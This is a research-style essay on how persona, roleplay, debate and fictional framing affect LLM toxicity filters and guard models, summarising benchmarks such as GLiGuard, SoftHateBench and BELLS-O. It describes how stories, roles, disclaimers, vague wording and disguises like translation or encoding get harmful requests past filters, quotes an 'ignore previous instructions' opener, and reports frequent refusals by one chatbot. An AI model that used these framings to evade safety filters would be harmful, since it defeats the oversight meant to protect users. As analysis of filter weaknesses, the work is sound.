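Later work found that the effect varies greatly between models. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested four Chinese models with a translated and slightly shortened list of the same personas. The researchers asked for remarks about 240 social groups and collected more than 1.4 million replies. For each combination of prompt and group, they divided the toxicity with a persona by the toxicity without one, then took the median of these ratios.

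With the worst personas, the median ratio was about 9 in Qwen-Turbo and above 10 in DeepSeek-V3. In Hunyuan-Standard it mostly stayed between 1 and 1.3, which Liu and colleagues attribute to cautious safety mechanisms and frequent refusals. In Ernie-4.5-Turbo, one persona produced a ratio above 40, but the starting point was close to zero. A hypothetical rise from 0.01 to 0.40, for example, is fortyfold but still ends below the 0.64 that ChatGPT reached with a sixfold rise. The ratios are therefore a poor guide to which chatbot's replies a reader would find most offensive.

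Newer models also play villains badly, which is nearly the opposite weakness. Yi and colleagues had language models score how faithfully various chatbots portrayed 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between flawed but good characters and egoists, so the difficulty starts with selfishness, before outright malice. Telling the chatbot that it *was* the character, not just *playing* it, made almost no difference.

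A chatbot can fail in this way and still produce toxic text. Yi and colleagues report that the chatbots often replaced a villain's subtle manipulation with superficial aggression. A Gorse who simply shouts insults would score badly for fidelity and could score very highly on Perspective, while a Gorse who quietly turned his customers against Pellwick would do the reverse. Yi and colleagues suspect that safety training causes the poor portrayals. Their results fit this explanation, but they compared finished models instead of training the same model with and without safety training. Further training on roleplay may also undo some safety training. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) cites two papers from 2025 in which such training weakened safety for some personas and scenarios.

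It is harder to tell how a current guard model classifies such characters' lines. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) ran Llama Guard 4 on lines that chatbots had produced in character, with the preceding turns as context. When the chatbot was Qwen3-8B, Llama Guard flagged 0.08% of moral characters' lines and 0.30% of immoral characters' lines. The rate for immoral characters rose to 0.69% when the researchers used a method that brings out a character's disposition more strongly. They conclude that the method strengthens fictional signals rather than harmful content.

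The low rates don't establish that. A filter would flag very few lines whether it correctly recognised harmless villainy or excused real abuse because a character was speaking. People would have to label the lines to tell which had happened. The check was also narrower than the question here, since it looked for actionable harm, and an insult to Pellwick isn't actionable in that sense.

### A role for the filter

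In their hate speech study, Yuan and colleagues gave the persona to the filter. They tested all 16 Myers–Briggs types, each with a short description, on Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B, Falcon3-Mamba-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using texts from three datasets. Changing one letter of the type reversed 63% of one model's answers.

| Dataset | Texts used | Which texts |
|---|---|---|
| CREHate | 365 | Posts that annotators from five English-speaking countries all called hate speech |
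| HateXplain | 1,142 | Texts labelled hateful or offensive |
| Davidson | 20,620 | Tweets labelled hateful or offensive |

The 63% disagreement is the largest between any two types for Qwen on the Davidson tweets. Other pairs were much closer. INTJ and ISTJ disagreed on 8% of the tweets, and ESTJ and ISTJ on 13%. Types described as analytical and orderly mostly agreed with one another, while those described as emotional and spontaneous disagreed more, both with the analytical types and among themselves.

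The test texts probably make the effect look larger than it would be on a forum. None of the three sets contains ordinary comments, which a filter would presumably pass under any personality. On the Davidson tweets, the models had to separate hateful language from merely offensive language, which people also find hard. CREHate is a cleaner test because everyone agreed on the label, so every "no" is a miss. Ministral often missed 70% or more of these posts and did worse than the other models under every personality. On CREHate, the choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of persona.

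The personas didn't reproduce how people with those personalities judge, either. Yuan and colleagues also surveyed 293 people, mostly students and staff at a university, who labelled 20 texts and gave their own personality type. People of the "feeling" types tended to call more of the texts hate speech, whereas in the models the "thinking" personas leaned further towards "yes". The models' judgements also varied much more than the people's, which Yuan and colleagues suggest may be because a model exaggerates the stereotype in its description. They acknowledge that the Myers–Briggs scheme has limited scientific validity, but this matters little for their purpose because they only needed 16 different descriptions.

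Political personas have had smaller effects. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had several models take a political questionnaire as each of 200,000 invented personas. For each model, they chose 400 personas with extreme results and used them in a hate speech task with 10,000 texts, most of them not hateful. Averaged over the personas, accuracy barely changed. Qwen2.5-32B went from 80.8% without a persona to 81.3% with one, and Llama-3.1-70B went from 78.0% to 78.3%.

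The filter's accuracy barely changes with the persona, but the kinds of errors it makes do. With personas from the authoritarian right, Llama-3.1-70B flagged 31.5% of the texts and missed about 26% of the hateful ones. With personas from the libertarian left, it flagged 36.7% and missed about 17%, but the extra false alarms largely offset the extra detections. The gap in flagging was wider for this model than for the eight-billion-parameter Llama, so a bigger model isn't necessarily less affected by personas. An earlier study of hateful memes, *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025), found no correlation between a persona's politics and its verdicts.

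Civelli and colleagues averaged over many personas in each political group, whereas Yuan and colleagues compared single personalities. Averaging can hide large differences between individuals, which may account for part of the gap between their results. The studies also used different types of text and model sizes. Whatever explains the gap, a deployer's instruction such as "you are a strict but fair moderator" is also a persona, and it can shift the balance between misses and false alarms without any visible change in accuracy.

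### Stories and roles among GLiGuard's misses

*GLiGuard* gives the most direct description of stories getting harmful material past a filter. Its model is an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters, built on Microsoft's DeBERTa-v3-base. It reads the text and the label descriptions together in one pass and scores each label, whereas Llama Guard generates its answer as text. GLiGuard's average F1 score on five sets of prompts was 87.7, compared with 88.7 for the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard.

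GLiGuard's developers reviewed some of its errors and found that several of the unsafe prompts it had missed placed a harmful request inside a long fictional narrative or gave the chatbot a role to play. One was about an author writing a cyberpunk novel in which a programmer finds a security flaw. Another was set in an imagined digital world with a named hero. These prompts asked for harmful material, so they are more like the case of dangerous instructions in a story than Gorse's opinion of his neighbours.

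GLiGuard's developers write that the length and sophistication of the narratives "appear to dilute the harm signal". They base this interpretation on examples, and didn't test whether shortening or removing the stories changed the verdict. They also don't report how many misses had a fictional frame. Ghorbanpour and Fraser's experiments on harmless sentences make dilution plausible, though those experiments used other models. But GLiGuard may also have missed the requests because they were vaguer than plain ones, or unlike anything in its training data. Some of the misses had no story, such as a request for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent.

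GLiGuard can also classify the trick a prompt uses, and one of its 11 categories is the use of a fictional persona or scenario to get an answer the chatbot would otherwise refuse. GPT-4.1 assigned the training labels for these categories, but only to unsafe prompts. Safe prompts were automatically labelled "benign", including any that involved roleplay, so the training data had no safe prompts labelled as using a persona or fiction.

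This could explain why the trick detector was of limited help. When the developers counted every prompt with a detected trick as unsafe, GLiGuard's F1 score rose from 97.7 to 98.7 on one set of plainly dangerous prompts but fell from 69.0 to 66.9 on OpenAI's moderation set. The average over the five sets fell slightly, and they left the rule out of their standard configuration. Their list of false alarms includes a prompt that told the chatbot to ignore its previous instructions and act as an experienced marketer. They blame the opening phrase, which often appears in attacks. Whatever the cause, roles appeared in some of the misses and at least one false alarm, so making the filter flag roles more readily would reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

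### Roleplay over many turns

The same error analysis includes messages that nobody could label correctly without context. Aegis 2.0, a widely used safety benchmark, labels "Yes, that is the one" and "Are you doing well today?" as unsafe prompts. Both come from longer conversations, which the annotators could see in full. GLiGuard received each message alone and classified it as safe. Its developers reasonably treat such cases as faults of the test, but a deployed filter that checks one message at a time lacks the same context.

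Roleplay makes the problem worse because players set up the frame once instead of beginning every line with "speaking as Gorse". Suppose a player and a chatbot have been playing the inn game for half an hour, and the chatbot, as Gorse, says, "They couldn't boil an egg." Whether the filter can interpret that line correctly depends on how much of the conversation it receives.

| What the filter receives | What the line appears to be |
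|---|---|
| The line alone | A rude remark about nobody in particular |
| The line and the player's question about people from Pellwick | A plain insult |
| The whole conversation, including the start of the game | A character's opinion |
| The whole conversation, in which the player has just asked to stop because her family is from Pellwick | An insult to someone who has asked for it to end |

Adding context can change the verdict, and adding more can change it back. This is less of a problem when a single message contains a story, because the frame and the insult arrive together. The last row differs in kind from the others because the player has stepped out of the fiction. Gorse's words and the game are the same as before, but anything the player now says about Pellwick reaches her as a real person.

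*RoleFUZZER* (2026), which tests whether chatbots keep to their assigned roles, includes this change in its rules. In one role, the chatbot plays a lich-king, an undead tyrant. It must stay in character during ordinary fictional conflict, but calm things down at once if the player uses a safeword, asks to stop, expresses discomfort or says they are under 18. Continuing with intense content after that is a clear breach, as is treating the safeword as a weakness to exploit within the story. To detect such a breach, a filter would need both the message with the safeword and the hostile line after it, and the two could be several turns apart.

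The obvious remedy is to give the filter the whole conversation, but filters differ greatly in how well they use it. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) compared several on human-written dialogues using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. Qwen3Guard reached 0.997, while the one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 reached only 0.695. However, a filter could separate harmful conversations from harmless ones very well without identifying whether Gorse or the player's real-life opponent was speaking. A long conversation also surrounds the insult with harmless words, so the context that identifies the speaker may make the insult easier to overlook.

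## Devil's advocate and debate: why one text supports two verdicts

The phrase "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church, which used to appoint an official to argue against making a candidate a saint. Everyone involved knew the Church had assigned him that side. People who write "let me play devil's advocate" online choose the side themselves, and readers have only their word that they don't believe what follows.

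This makes a debate frame harder to judge than a fictional one. A debater is talking about actual people and wants readers to take the claim seriously, while a novelist isn't asking anyone to agree with Gorse. A good argument can persuade someone even if the person making it doesn't believe it. Attribution doesn't help much, because a devil's advocate speaks in his own voice.

### One post by two authors

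Suppose a forum receives the devil's-advocate post about Pellwick twice, from different accounts. One belongs to a student whose debating club has assigned her to defend the motion that Pellwick can't cook. She posts her opening line to find out what objections people will raise. The other belongs to a man who has disliked Pellwick for years. A moderator removed his last insult, so he has put "let me play devil's advocate" in front of this one.

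If the forum forbids insults meant to demean people, his post breaks the rule and hers doesn't. But a filter that reads only the text receives the same 15 words from both. If it gives both posts the same verdict, it's wrong about one of them. A more capable model would do no better, because the fact that separates the posts isn't in its input.

### The odds that a post is hostile

A filter can still estimate how likely such a post is to be hostile. Let $H$ stand for a hostile author, $D$ for an author who is only debating, and $t$ for the text. Bayes' rule in its odds form is

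$$\frac{P(H \mid t)}{P(D \mid t)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(D)} \times \frac{P(t \mid H)}{P(t \mid D)}$$

The prior odds, $P(H)/P(D)$, measure how common hostile authors are compared with debaters, before anyone reads the post. The likelihood ratio, $P(t \mid H)/P(t \mid D)$, measures how many times more likely a hostile author is than a debater to write this text.

On a hypothetical forum, hostile authors write 30 of every 100 devil's-advocate posts, and they word them exactly as debaters do. The prior odds that a post is hostile are therefore 3 to 7. Because the wording is equally likely from either group, the likelihood ratio is 1, and reading a post leaves the probability that it is hostile at 30%.

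| What the filter does | Hostile posts passed | Debaters' posts flagged | Errors per 100 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Flags half at random | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Flags nothing | 30 | 0 | 30 |

If the filter flags a random share $q$ of the posts, it makes $30(1-q) + 70q = 30 + 40q$ errors per 100 on average, which is lowest when $q$ is zero. No text-only filter can therefore have an average error rate below 30% here. The filter that reaches this minimum is useless because it misses every hostile post.

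An operator may not want to minimise the number of errors. If passing a hostile post is three times as bad as flagging a debater's, the weighted error total per 100 posts is 90 for flagging nothing and 70 for flagging everything. The operator would then flag everything and accept more than twice as many errors. This weighting determines which authors are misjudged, but it doesn't make the filter any better at distinguishing hostile posts from debaters' posts.

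Sincerely hostile posters and debaters presumably write a little differently, but this helps a filter less than one might expect. Suppose 60% of the hostile posts and 20% of the debaters' posts give no reasons for the claim. The likelihood ratio for a post without reasons is then 3, so the odds that it is hostile rise from 3 to 7 to 9 to 7, a probability of about 56%. A filter that flags these posts catches 18 of the 30 hostile ones and wrongly flags 14 of the 70 others. It also misses 12 hostile posts, so it makes 26 errors per 100 posts, only four fewer than a filter that flags nothing.

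Evidence from outside the text can be much stronger. If half of the hostile authors have insulted Pellwick in the past week, compared with one in 20 debaters, a recent insult has a likelihood ratio of 10. It raises the odds that the post is hostile from 3:7 to 30:7, or a probability of 81%. Where the post appears changes the prior odds. On the debating club's own page, where perhaps 2% of such posts are hostile, the same words are almost certainly an exercise.

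The disclaimer may also be weak evidence because anyone can easily add it. At first, debaters might use it far more often than hostile posters do, which would make it a good sign of an innocent purpose. But once people notice that a filter passes posts with the disclaimer, hostile posters have a reason to use it too, and its likelihood ratio moves towards 1.

### Judging intent, content or effect

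The 30% minimum exists because the rule makes the correct label depend on the author's purpose. Some filter prompts also make the label depend on purpose. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes one under which a model should label a tweet as hate speech only if, among other conditions, the language "is intended to be derogatory". The model receives the tweet and nothing about its author. Yue and Vance's main prompt is closer to a rule about effect, since its wording nearly matches Perspective API's definition. It also allows the answer "hard to say". A content rule, such as one that forbids calling a group of people stupid, would depend on neither purpose nor reaction.

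| Rule | The student's post | The hostile poster's post | Missing from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent: no insults meant to demean | Acceptable | Toxic | The author's purpose |
| Content: no calling a group stupid | Toxic | Toxic | Nothing |
| Effect: nothing likely to drive readers away | Depends on the readers | The same, if the readers are the same | Who the readers are |

A rule based on intent matches how people usually assign blame, and it allows a debating club to argue the unpopular side. But a moderator often can't apply it to a short post, and it rewards people for claiming good intentions, whether or not they have them.

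Under a content rule, a model that recognises accusations of stupidity could, in principle, make no errors on these posts. It would do so by flagging all 100, including the 70 by debaters. Under an intent rule, a filter that flags everything would remove the same 70 posts, but those removals would count as errors. A forum that switched from an intent rule to a content rule could therefore report a much lower error rate while removing just as much debate.

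An effect rule addresses the complaint that a debater's argument may hurt or persuade readers whatever its author believes. It lets a forum treat the same post differently on the club's page and on Pellwick's community page. However, it makes the author responsible for readers' reactions, which vary. The post becomes acceptable if people in Pellwick find the egg joke funny, and a well-founded criticism may be unacceptable because it upsets its readers.

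*xList-Hate* (2026) divides the judgement into a checklist, with separate items for derogation, dehumanisation and endorsement. A model could mark the Pellwick post as derogatory with high confidence and have low confidence only about endorsement. The filter would still need a rule for turning "derogatory, endorsement unknown" into a verdict.

A forum could also judge how people argue instead of what they believe. *Modeling Appropriate Language in Argumentation* (2023) classifies faults such as emotions too strong for the issue, failure to take the issue seriously and lack of openness to other people's arguments. Excessive emotion is at least partly visible in the text, but openness is harder to judge. The student may not be open to other arguments until after Friday.

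### How platforms treat intent

Platform policies often mix these rules. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2025) quotes several policies as they stood in May 2024. TikTok's definition of hate speech covered content that "intends to or does attack" people over protected characteristics, so either purpose or content was enough. Instagram said it might allow people to share hate speech to challenge it or raise awareness, and asked them to express their intent clearly.

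Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy has a similar exception for people who repeat someone else's speech to condemn it or report on it. The exception applies where the speaker's intention is clear, and Meta may remove the post where it isn't. Ambiguity can therefore count against the speaker under Meta's policy, but not under the filter in the example that made the fewest errors by flagging nothing.

It is less clear how Meta's policy would apply to a devil's advocate. The policy bans allegations of stupidity against people on the basis of characteristics such as national origin. A home town isn't on the list, but if Pellwick were a country, the post would fall under the ban. The student isn't condemning or reporting the insult, so the exception for other people's speech doesn't obviously cover her. The policy also allows some calls for exclusion and insulting language in discussions of political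 or religious topics, such as immigration. An earlier version required people to indicate their intent clearly in these discussions, but the current version doesn't. A debater therefore seems to have more freedom when arguing about immigration than when arguing about eggs.

Context can help or hurt a speaker's case. Meta's *Community Standards* allow the company to remove ambiguous or implicit language if additional context makes it reasonable to conclude that a post breaks the rules. Meta has also misapplied exceptions when a post's purpose was fairly plain. In *Slurs in Positive Context*, the company says that it removed five posts containing slurs and restored them after its Oversight Board raised the cases. One was a video from India about a 19th-century revolutionary, with a caption that presented its use of a caste slur as an acknowledgement of historical resistance. Five disputed cases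 don't show how often Meta makes this mistake, but a devil's advocate's post would usually give a moderator less evidence of its purpose than that caption did.

Training data often lacks the information that intent rules require. Wang and colleagues reviewed the papers behind 42 datasets of abusive content and found that 20 mentioned intent in their annotation instructions or definitions. Only 15 gave annotators any context, such as the surrounding conversation or details about the user. They also reviewed 168 papers on detection models, and 16 of those used information about the user. They conclude that current systems can't reliably infer intent from short text. More context would sometimes help, but they acknowledge that it can also reduce agreement, because annotators may interpret the same background differently.

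On Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and others try to talk them out of it. *ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (2018) lists the forum's submission rules, which require posters to hold the view personally and be open to changing it. A LessWrong post proposing a similar feature, *suggestion implement a change my view feature*, paraphrases this as a ban on playing devil's advocate. The subreddit also forbids users to accuse one another of bad faith, according to *MoMoE* (2025), so a reader who thinks a poster is lying about his beliefs isn't supposed to say so in the thread.

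For offensive comments, r/ChangeMyView relies much less on intent. Under the guidance reproduced in *Venire* (2024), the rule against rudeness protects other users of the forum, not groups in general, because the forum often aims to change offensive views. A group insult still breaks the rule if it is clearly aimed at another commenter. The forum could therefore allow "People from Pellwick are too dim to boil an egg" as a general opinion but not as a reply to someone who has just said she comes from Pellwick. A filter that also received the earlier comment could apply much of this rule without determining whether the author believed the insult.

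Even when a forum has detailed rules that its users support, people disagree about how to apply them. Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, surveyed 798 users. For each of four of the five rules, more than 70% rated their support at least four out of five. But when users judged actual comments, the estimated correlation between community opinion and the moderators' decisions was only 0.14 to 0.45, depending on the rule. It was only slightly higher when users tried to predict those decisions. Users had reported all of these comments, so the sample left out most of the easy cases. That probably lowered the correlations, but reported comments are also the ones moderators have to decide on.

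### Turning hostility into neutral argument

The Pellwick post contains an insult, but a debater can leave that out and lead readers to the same hostile conclusion with neutral statements. Researchers call this *soft hate speech*, and a content rule that looks for insults will tend to miss it. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) is a benchmark that measures how often filters miss it.

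Their method starts with a hostile conclusion and works backwards to statements that would support it. It uses a theory of argument, the Argumentum Model of Topics, which separates what a speaker says from what the audience infers. An invented Pellwick version would look like this:

| Part of the argument | Pellwick version | Appears in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Widely shared belief | Cooks who fail a hygiene test put diners at risk. | Yes |
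| Claim about the group | Cooks from Pellwick have failed the county hygiene test three years running. | Yes |
| Premise | Cooks from Pellwick put diners at risk. | No |
| General rule | Keep anything that puts diners at risk out of the kitchen. | No |
| Hostile conclusion | Keep people from Pellwick out of the village-hall kitchen. | No |

Readers see only the belief and the claim, and they supply the conclusion themselves. If the claim is true, a county food inspector might write the same two sentences in a report. The benchmark's makers can label their version hateful because they know which conclusion they started from. A filter doesn't have that information, just as it has no information about which author wrote the devil's-advocate post.

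The hostile conclusions came from real posts. Su and colleagues gathered 265,959 posts and comments from six public datasets, then removed near-duplicates, very short texts and texts without a hate label. Of the rest, they kept the 16,426 that more than seven of 11 detectors flagged. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, extracted the hostile conclusion and the target of each post. It then generated possible arguments using one of eight common patterns of reasoning, such as cause and effect or an appeal to authority.

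A search procedure chose among these arguments by scoring each step of inference:

$$r = \log\frac{\text{Effect} + \varepsilon}{\text{Cost} + \varepsilon}$$

*Effect* is high when a separate model judges that one statement follows from another and doesn't contradict it. *Cost* estimates how hard the step is to process. It rises when the step is poorly supported, when language models find the wording surprising or uncertain, and when the new statement is redundant. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the calculation stable. A high score means the step seems convincing and easy to follow, but models made these estimates, and nobody measured whether the arguments persuaded people.

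Su and colleagues took the highest-scoring arguments for each target group, up to 300 per group, and had trained annotators check them. This gave 4,745 arguments about 28 groups. Each exists in four versions, one per tier:

- The *hard* tier has the original hateful post.
- The *base* soft tier has the neutral argument, with the target named.
- The *vague-group* tier replaces the name with an indirect reference.
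- The *vague-hostility* tier rewrites the argument as a social media post with disclaimers and insinuation, and without naming the target.

In the Pellwick case, a vague-hostility post might start by saying that the writer has nothing against anyone's home town.

### How much soft hate the filters caught

Su and colleagues tested 12 systems: three encoder classifiers, six general-purpose language models and three guard models. Their metric, the Hate Success Rate, is the share of items that a system flags, so a higher rate means better detection, not more evasion.

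| System | Hard | Base | Vague group | Vague hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 76.8% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.6% | 70.4% | 49.4% | 49.8% |
| Gemma3-4B | 97.4% | 73.5% | 56.8% | 42.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.7% | 48.9% | 28.6% | 10.7% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 82.2% | 61.1% | 37.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 57.9% | 27.7% | 70.8% | 42.1% |
| LlamaGuard3-1B | 71.2% | 16.5% | 5.2% | 0.6% |

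On average, the systems flagged about three quarters of the hard posts and a fifth of the vague-hostility ones. GPT-5-mini did best on the vague-hostility tier but still missed half of the posts, and LlamaGuard3-1B flagged almost none of them. The encoder classifiers averaged only 16.8% even on the base tier, as one might expect of models that rely heavily on hateful words. GPT-OSS-20B, which can reason before it answers, did worse than the much smaller Gemma3-4B on every tier, so reasoning by itself wasn't enough.

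Qwen3Guard-4B was the exception. It flagged far more items when an indirect reference replaced the group's name, and more than it flagged among the original hateful posts. Su and colleagues interpret this as greater sensitivity to coded references, but the indirect wording itself may trigger the flags, regardless of the argument. Testing that would require harmless posts with similar wording.

Scores fall from the hard tier to the base tier partly because of how Su and colleagues chose the items. They included a hateful post only if most of the 11 detectors flagged it, and several of those detectors were among the 12 systems tested, which raises the hard-tier scores. But the neutral arguments had to pass a safety filter made from two other classifiers. The selection matters less for differences between the three soft tiers, since they all use the same 4,745 arguments.

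The systems also used different definitions. The general-purpose models received a prompt that counted advocacy of exclusion or removal of rights as hateful, while the guard models used their own categories. Llama Guard 3's definition of hate requires text to demean or dehumanise people, which two sentences about a hygiene test arguably don't do. Its low scores may therefore reflect both a narrower definition and a failure to follow the argument. All 12 systems date from 2025 or earlier, and the guard models are small, so the percentages may not hold for current filters.

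### Misses and contested labels

A detection rate of 21.2% means a miss rate of 78.8% only if every item is hateful. Su and colleagues had three annotators check 500 arguments in all three soft versions and decide whether a reader could infer a hostile position from the text, without relying on slurs or threats. The table compares the share of items that a majority of annotators accepted with the average detection rate.

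| Soft tier | Accepted by most annotators | Average detection rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 85.0% | 43.5% | 41.5 points |
| Vague group | 76.0% | 32.9% | 43.1 points |
| Vague hostility | 64.0% | 21.2% | 42.8 points |

A filter that agreed perfectly with these majorities would score only 85%, 76% and 64%. The difference between people and filters is nearly the same in each tier. From the base tier to the vague-hostility tier, average detection fell by about 22 points and the annotators' acceptance fell by 21. The filters already fall far short on the base tier, and the extra vagueness seems to have made the hostility harder for everyone to see, so it may not expose any additional weakness in the filters.

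These averages don't show which items the filters got wrong. GPT-5-mini flagged 49.8% of the vague-hostility tier, and the sample suggests that people would accept 64% of it. If everything GPT-5-mini flagged was in that 64%, it missed 14.2% of the tier, or 22% of the accepted items. If it instead flagged every item that people would reject, it missed 78% of the accepted ones. LlamaGuard3-1B flagged so little that it must have missed about 99% of the accepted items, whichever ones it flagged. That is a clear failure if the annotators' standard is right.

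That standard is fairly generous to the benchmark, because someone may agree that a hostile position can be inferred from the hygiene post and still think a forum should leave it up. The share that people would call toxic under an actual policy could therefore be lower than 64%. Annotators had already checked the base items when Su and colleagues selected them, yet 15% of the sample failed this further check.

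It would help to know why the annotators disagreed. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic reasoning in context, separates annotation errors from differences of perspective and from cases where different answers are all correct. Su and colleagues don't sort their disagreements in this way. Devil's-advocate posts would produce a kind of disagreement that fits none of these groups well, because two annotators could share the same values and read the post with equal care but guess differently about the author.

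Results by topic also suggest that some labels are disputable. The systems did worst on politics and ideology and on socio-economic class, where hostility often resembles legitimate debate, as Su and colleagues observe. On the base tier, GPT-5-mini flagged 84.7% of the arguments about gay and lesbian people but only 20% of those about elites. The gap could reflect a bias in the model, but it may also be correct not to flag some of the arguments about elites, because criticizing elites is an ordinary part of politics and many policies don't protect them as a group.

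### Supplying the missing premise

Su and colleagues tested whether the models fail to recognise hostility or fail to infer the unstated steps. They gave three of the general-purpose models the same soft texts again with the premise added. This raised Qwen3-4B's detection rate on the vague-hostility tier from 23.0% to 92.4%, and adding the general rule as well raised it to 94.2%. They conclude that the failures come mainly from missing steps of inference, and that filters need to reason about arguments.

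The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. In the Pellwick version, the added premise would be "Cooks from Pellwick put diners at risk." That sentence names the group that the vague-hostility post left unnamed and makes the accusation openly. A model that read only this sentence might flag it. The experiment suggests that Qwen3-4B will call such a statement hateful once it's explicit, but not that the model connected the statement to the original text.

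The test also contained no harmless items, so a model that answered "hateful" to everything would have scored 100%. Adding premises to harmless arguments would show how much they increase false alarms. Giving the model the premise without the post would show whether it needs the post. Having the model write the premise itself would be closer to what a deployed filter has to do.

### The harmless arguments

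Su and colleagues also built a smaller SoftHateBench set with harmless texts, separate from the main test. They sampled 500 hostile conclusions and had DeepSeek-V3.1 write non-hostile counterparts, for instance that a group should be welcomed instead of restricted. They then generated arguments for these with the same method. On a balanced sample of 500 hostile and harmless items, the annotators' majority verdict matched the intended label 85.7% of the time. On the benchmark's combined hostile and harmless items, GPT-5-mini was 72.6% accurate, DeepSeek-V3.1 62.3%, and GPT-OSS 55.1%.

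Su and colleagues don't report false-positive rates for this set, but we can estimate them from the accuracy and F1 scores if we assume that half of the items were harmless. The estimated false-positive rates are about 5% for GPT-5-mini, 0% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.5% for GPT-OSS. The estimated detection rates are about 50%, 25% and 11%, respectively, which match these models' results on the vague-hostility tier, so the assumption is probably right. If so, the models' low accuracy comes almost entirely from hostile items they failed to flag.

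The harmless arguments in this set favour the groups they discuss, so a filter could clear many of them just by detecting the friendly tone. Arguments that criticise a group or call for restrictions without hostility, such as the inspector's report or the student's speech, are harder to classify, and the set excludes them by design. A filter could therefore pass almost all of the set's harmless items and still flag most of a debating club's work. The low false-positive rates don't, on their own, justify lowering the threshold to catch more soft hate.

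SoftHateBench contains no texts that present themselves as devil's advocacy, and there appears to be no published study of how toxicity filters treat them. Its vague-hostility tier comes closest, because those posts include disclaimers. But Su and colleagues hid the target and reworded the argument in the same step, so the results don't show the effect of the disclaimers alone.

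## How often framed rewrites pass LLM filters

Suppose someone takes 1,000 insults about Pellwick that a filter flags, rewrites each one as a line in a short story, and runs the filter again. The filter passes 400 of the stories, so the headline evasion rate is 40%. Raters then read all 1,000 and find only 750 still toxic. In the other 250 the rewriting lost the insult, perhaps because Gorse now just grumbles about the soup. (All these numbers are invented.)

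The headline pass rate of 40% is consistent with the filter missing anywhere from 20% to 53% of the toxic stories. If all 250 harmless stories are among the 400 that passed, the filter missed 150 of the 750 toxic stories, or 20%. If it flagged all 250 harmless stories, then all 400 that passed were toxic, and it missed 53%.

Automatic rewriting can lose content. For their benchmark BELLS-O, Waibl and colleagues had a language model translate 720 requests into languages that models handle poorly. After five attempts, 74 of the translations (about 10%) still failed a quality check. A model that writes a story around an insult has more freedom than a translator, so it could easily soften the insult.

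### The settings behind a rate

A filter's accuracy depends on its instructions, so its name alone doesn't identify what a study tested. Waibl and colleagues compared three prompts for generalist filters on 1,400 plain requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 74.5% accurate with a prompt of a few sentences and 84.5% accurate with a longer one. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 86.1% with a longer prompt that described the job without listing the harm categories. The benchmark uses the short prompt for every generalist, which treats them equally but understates how accurate Claude Sonnet 4.6 can be.

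Guard models can be just as sensitive to the prompt template. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) ran five of them with seven templates each. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by one percentage point, while ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. ShieldGemma-2B also flagged only 3% of the plain hate speech in BELLS-O, but 82.2% of the original hateful posts in Su and colleagues' benchmark. Those posts were chosen partly because detectors flagged them, but the gap is so large that the set-up probably contributed too.

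A filter's detection rate depends on its threshold or, if it returns labels, on which labels count as harmful. Qwen3Guard-8B detected 94.9% of plain harmful requests when Waibl and colleagues counted its "controversial" label as harmful and 82.3% when they didn't.

Some filters do not return a verdict on every request. The small open model gpt-oss-20b gave a usable answer to only 4,213 of the benchmark's 5,507 disguised harmful requests, and its 70.0% detection rate is calculated from those answers alone. The rate would be about 54% if the missing answers counted as passes and about 77% if they counted as flags. The right figure depends on whether the deployer's software allows or blocks a request when the filter gives no usable answer.

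The success rate for a single rewrite also understates a determined writer's chance of getting an insult past the filter. If each frame had a 20% chance of working and a writer tried five, the chance that at least one worked would be $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%. That figure is too high because it assumes the attempts are independent, and a filter that flags one story about Gorse will probably flag the next.

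### Framed requests in BELLS-O

The disguised requests in BELLS-O start from 720 plain ones, 620 harmful and 100 harmless. The benchmark has 13 disguise techniques, none of which is a debate frame. One of them, hypothetical framing, covers screenplays and thought experiments. For both hypothetical and persona framing, a language model first invents a scenario in which the request would be plausible, then combines the scenario with the request.

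Scenarios are expensive to generate, so the benchmark applies only one of five scenario techniques to each request: personas, hypotheticals, appeals to authority, nested imagined scenes, or scenarios that exploit human failings such as deference to social proof. An even rotation would give each technique about 124 harmful requests and 20 harmless ones. The benchmark's main table reports the five techniques together. Separate false-positive rates for personas and hypotheticals would mean little anyway, because with 20 harmless requests, a measured rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 8% to 42%.

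The table gives median rates by technique for the 14 generalist filters and the five dedicated detectors, which are small models built to recognise attempts to manipulate a chatbot. Waibl and colleagues ran each specialised system only on its main task, so this part of the benchmark doesn't include guard models such as Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard.

| How the request is disguised | Generalists: detection / false positives | Dedicated detectors: detection / false positives |
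|---|---|---|
| Persona, hypothetical and other scenarios | 85.9% / 16.8% | 70.5% / 70.0% |
| Encoded characters | 91.4% / 2.1% | 54.7% / 43.0% |
| Translation into a rarely supported language | 80.2% / 0.0% | 16.6% / 8.1% |
| Placed in code-like structures | 96.2% / 43.5% | 89.4% / 82.0% |
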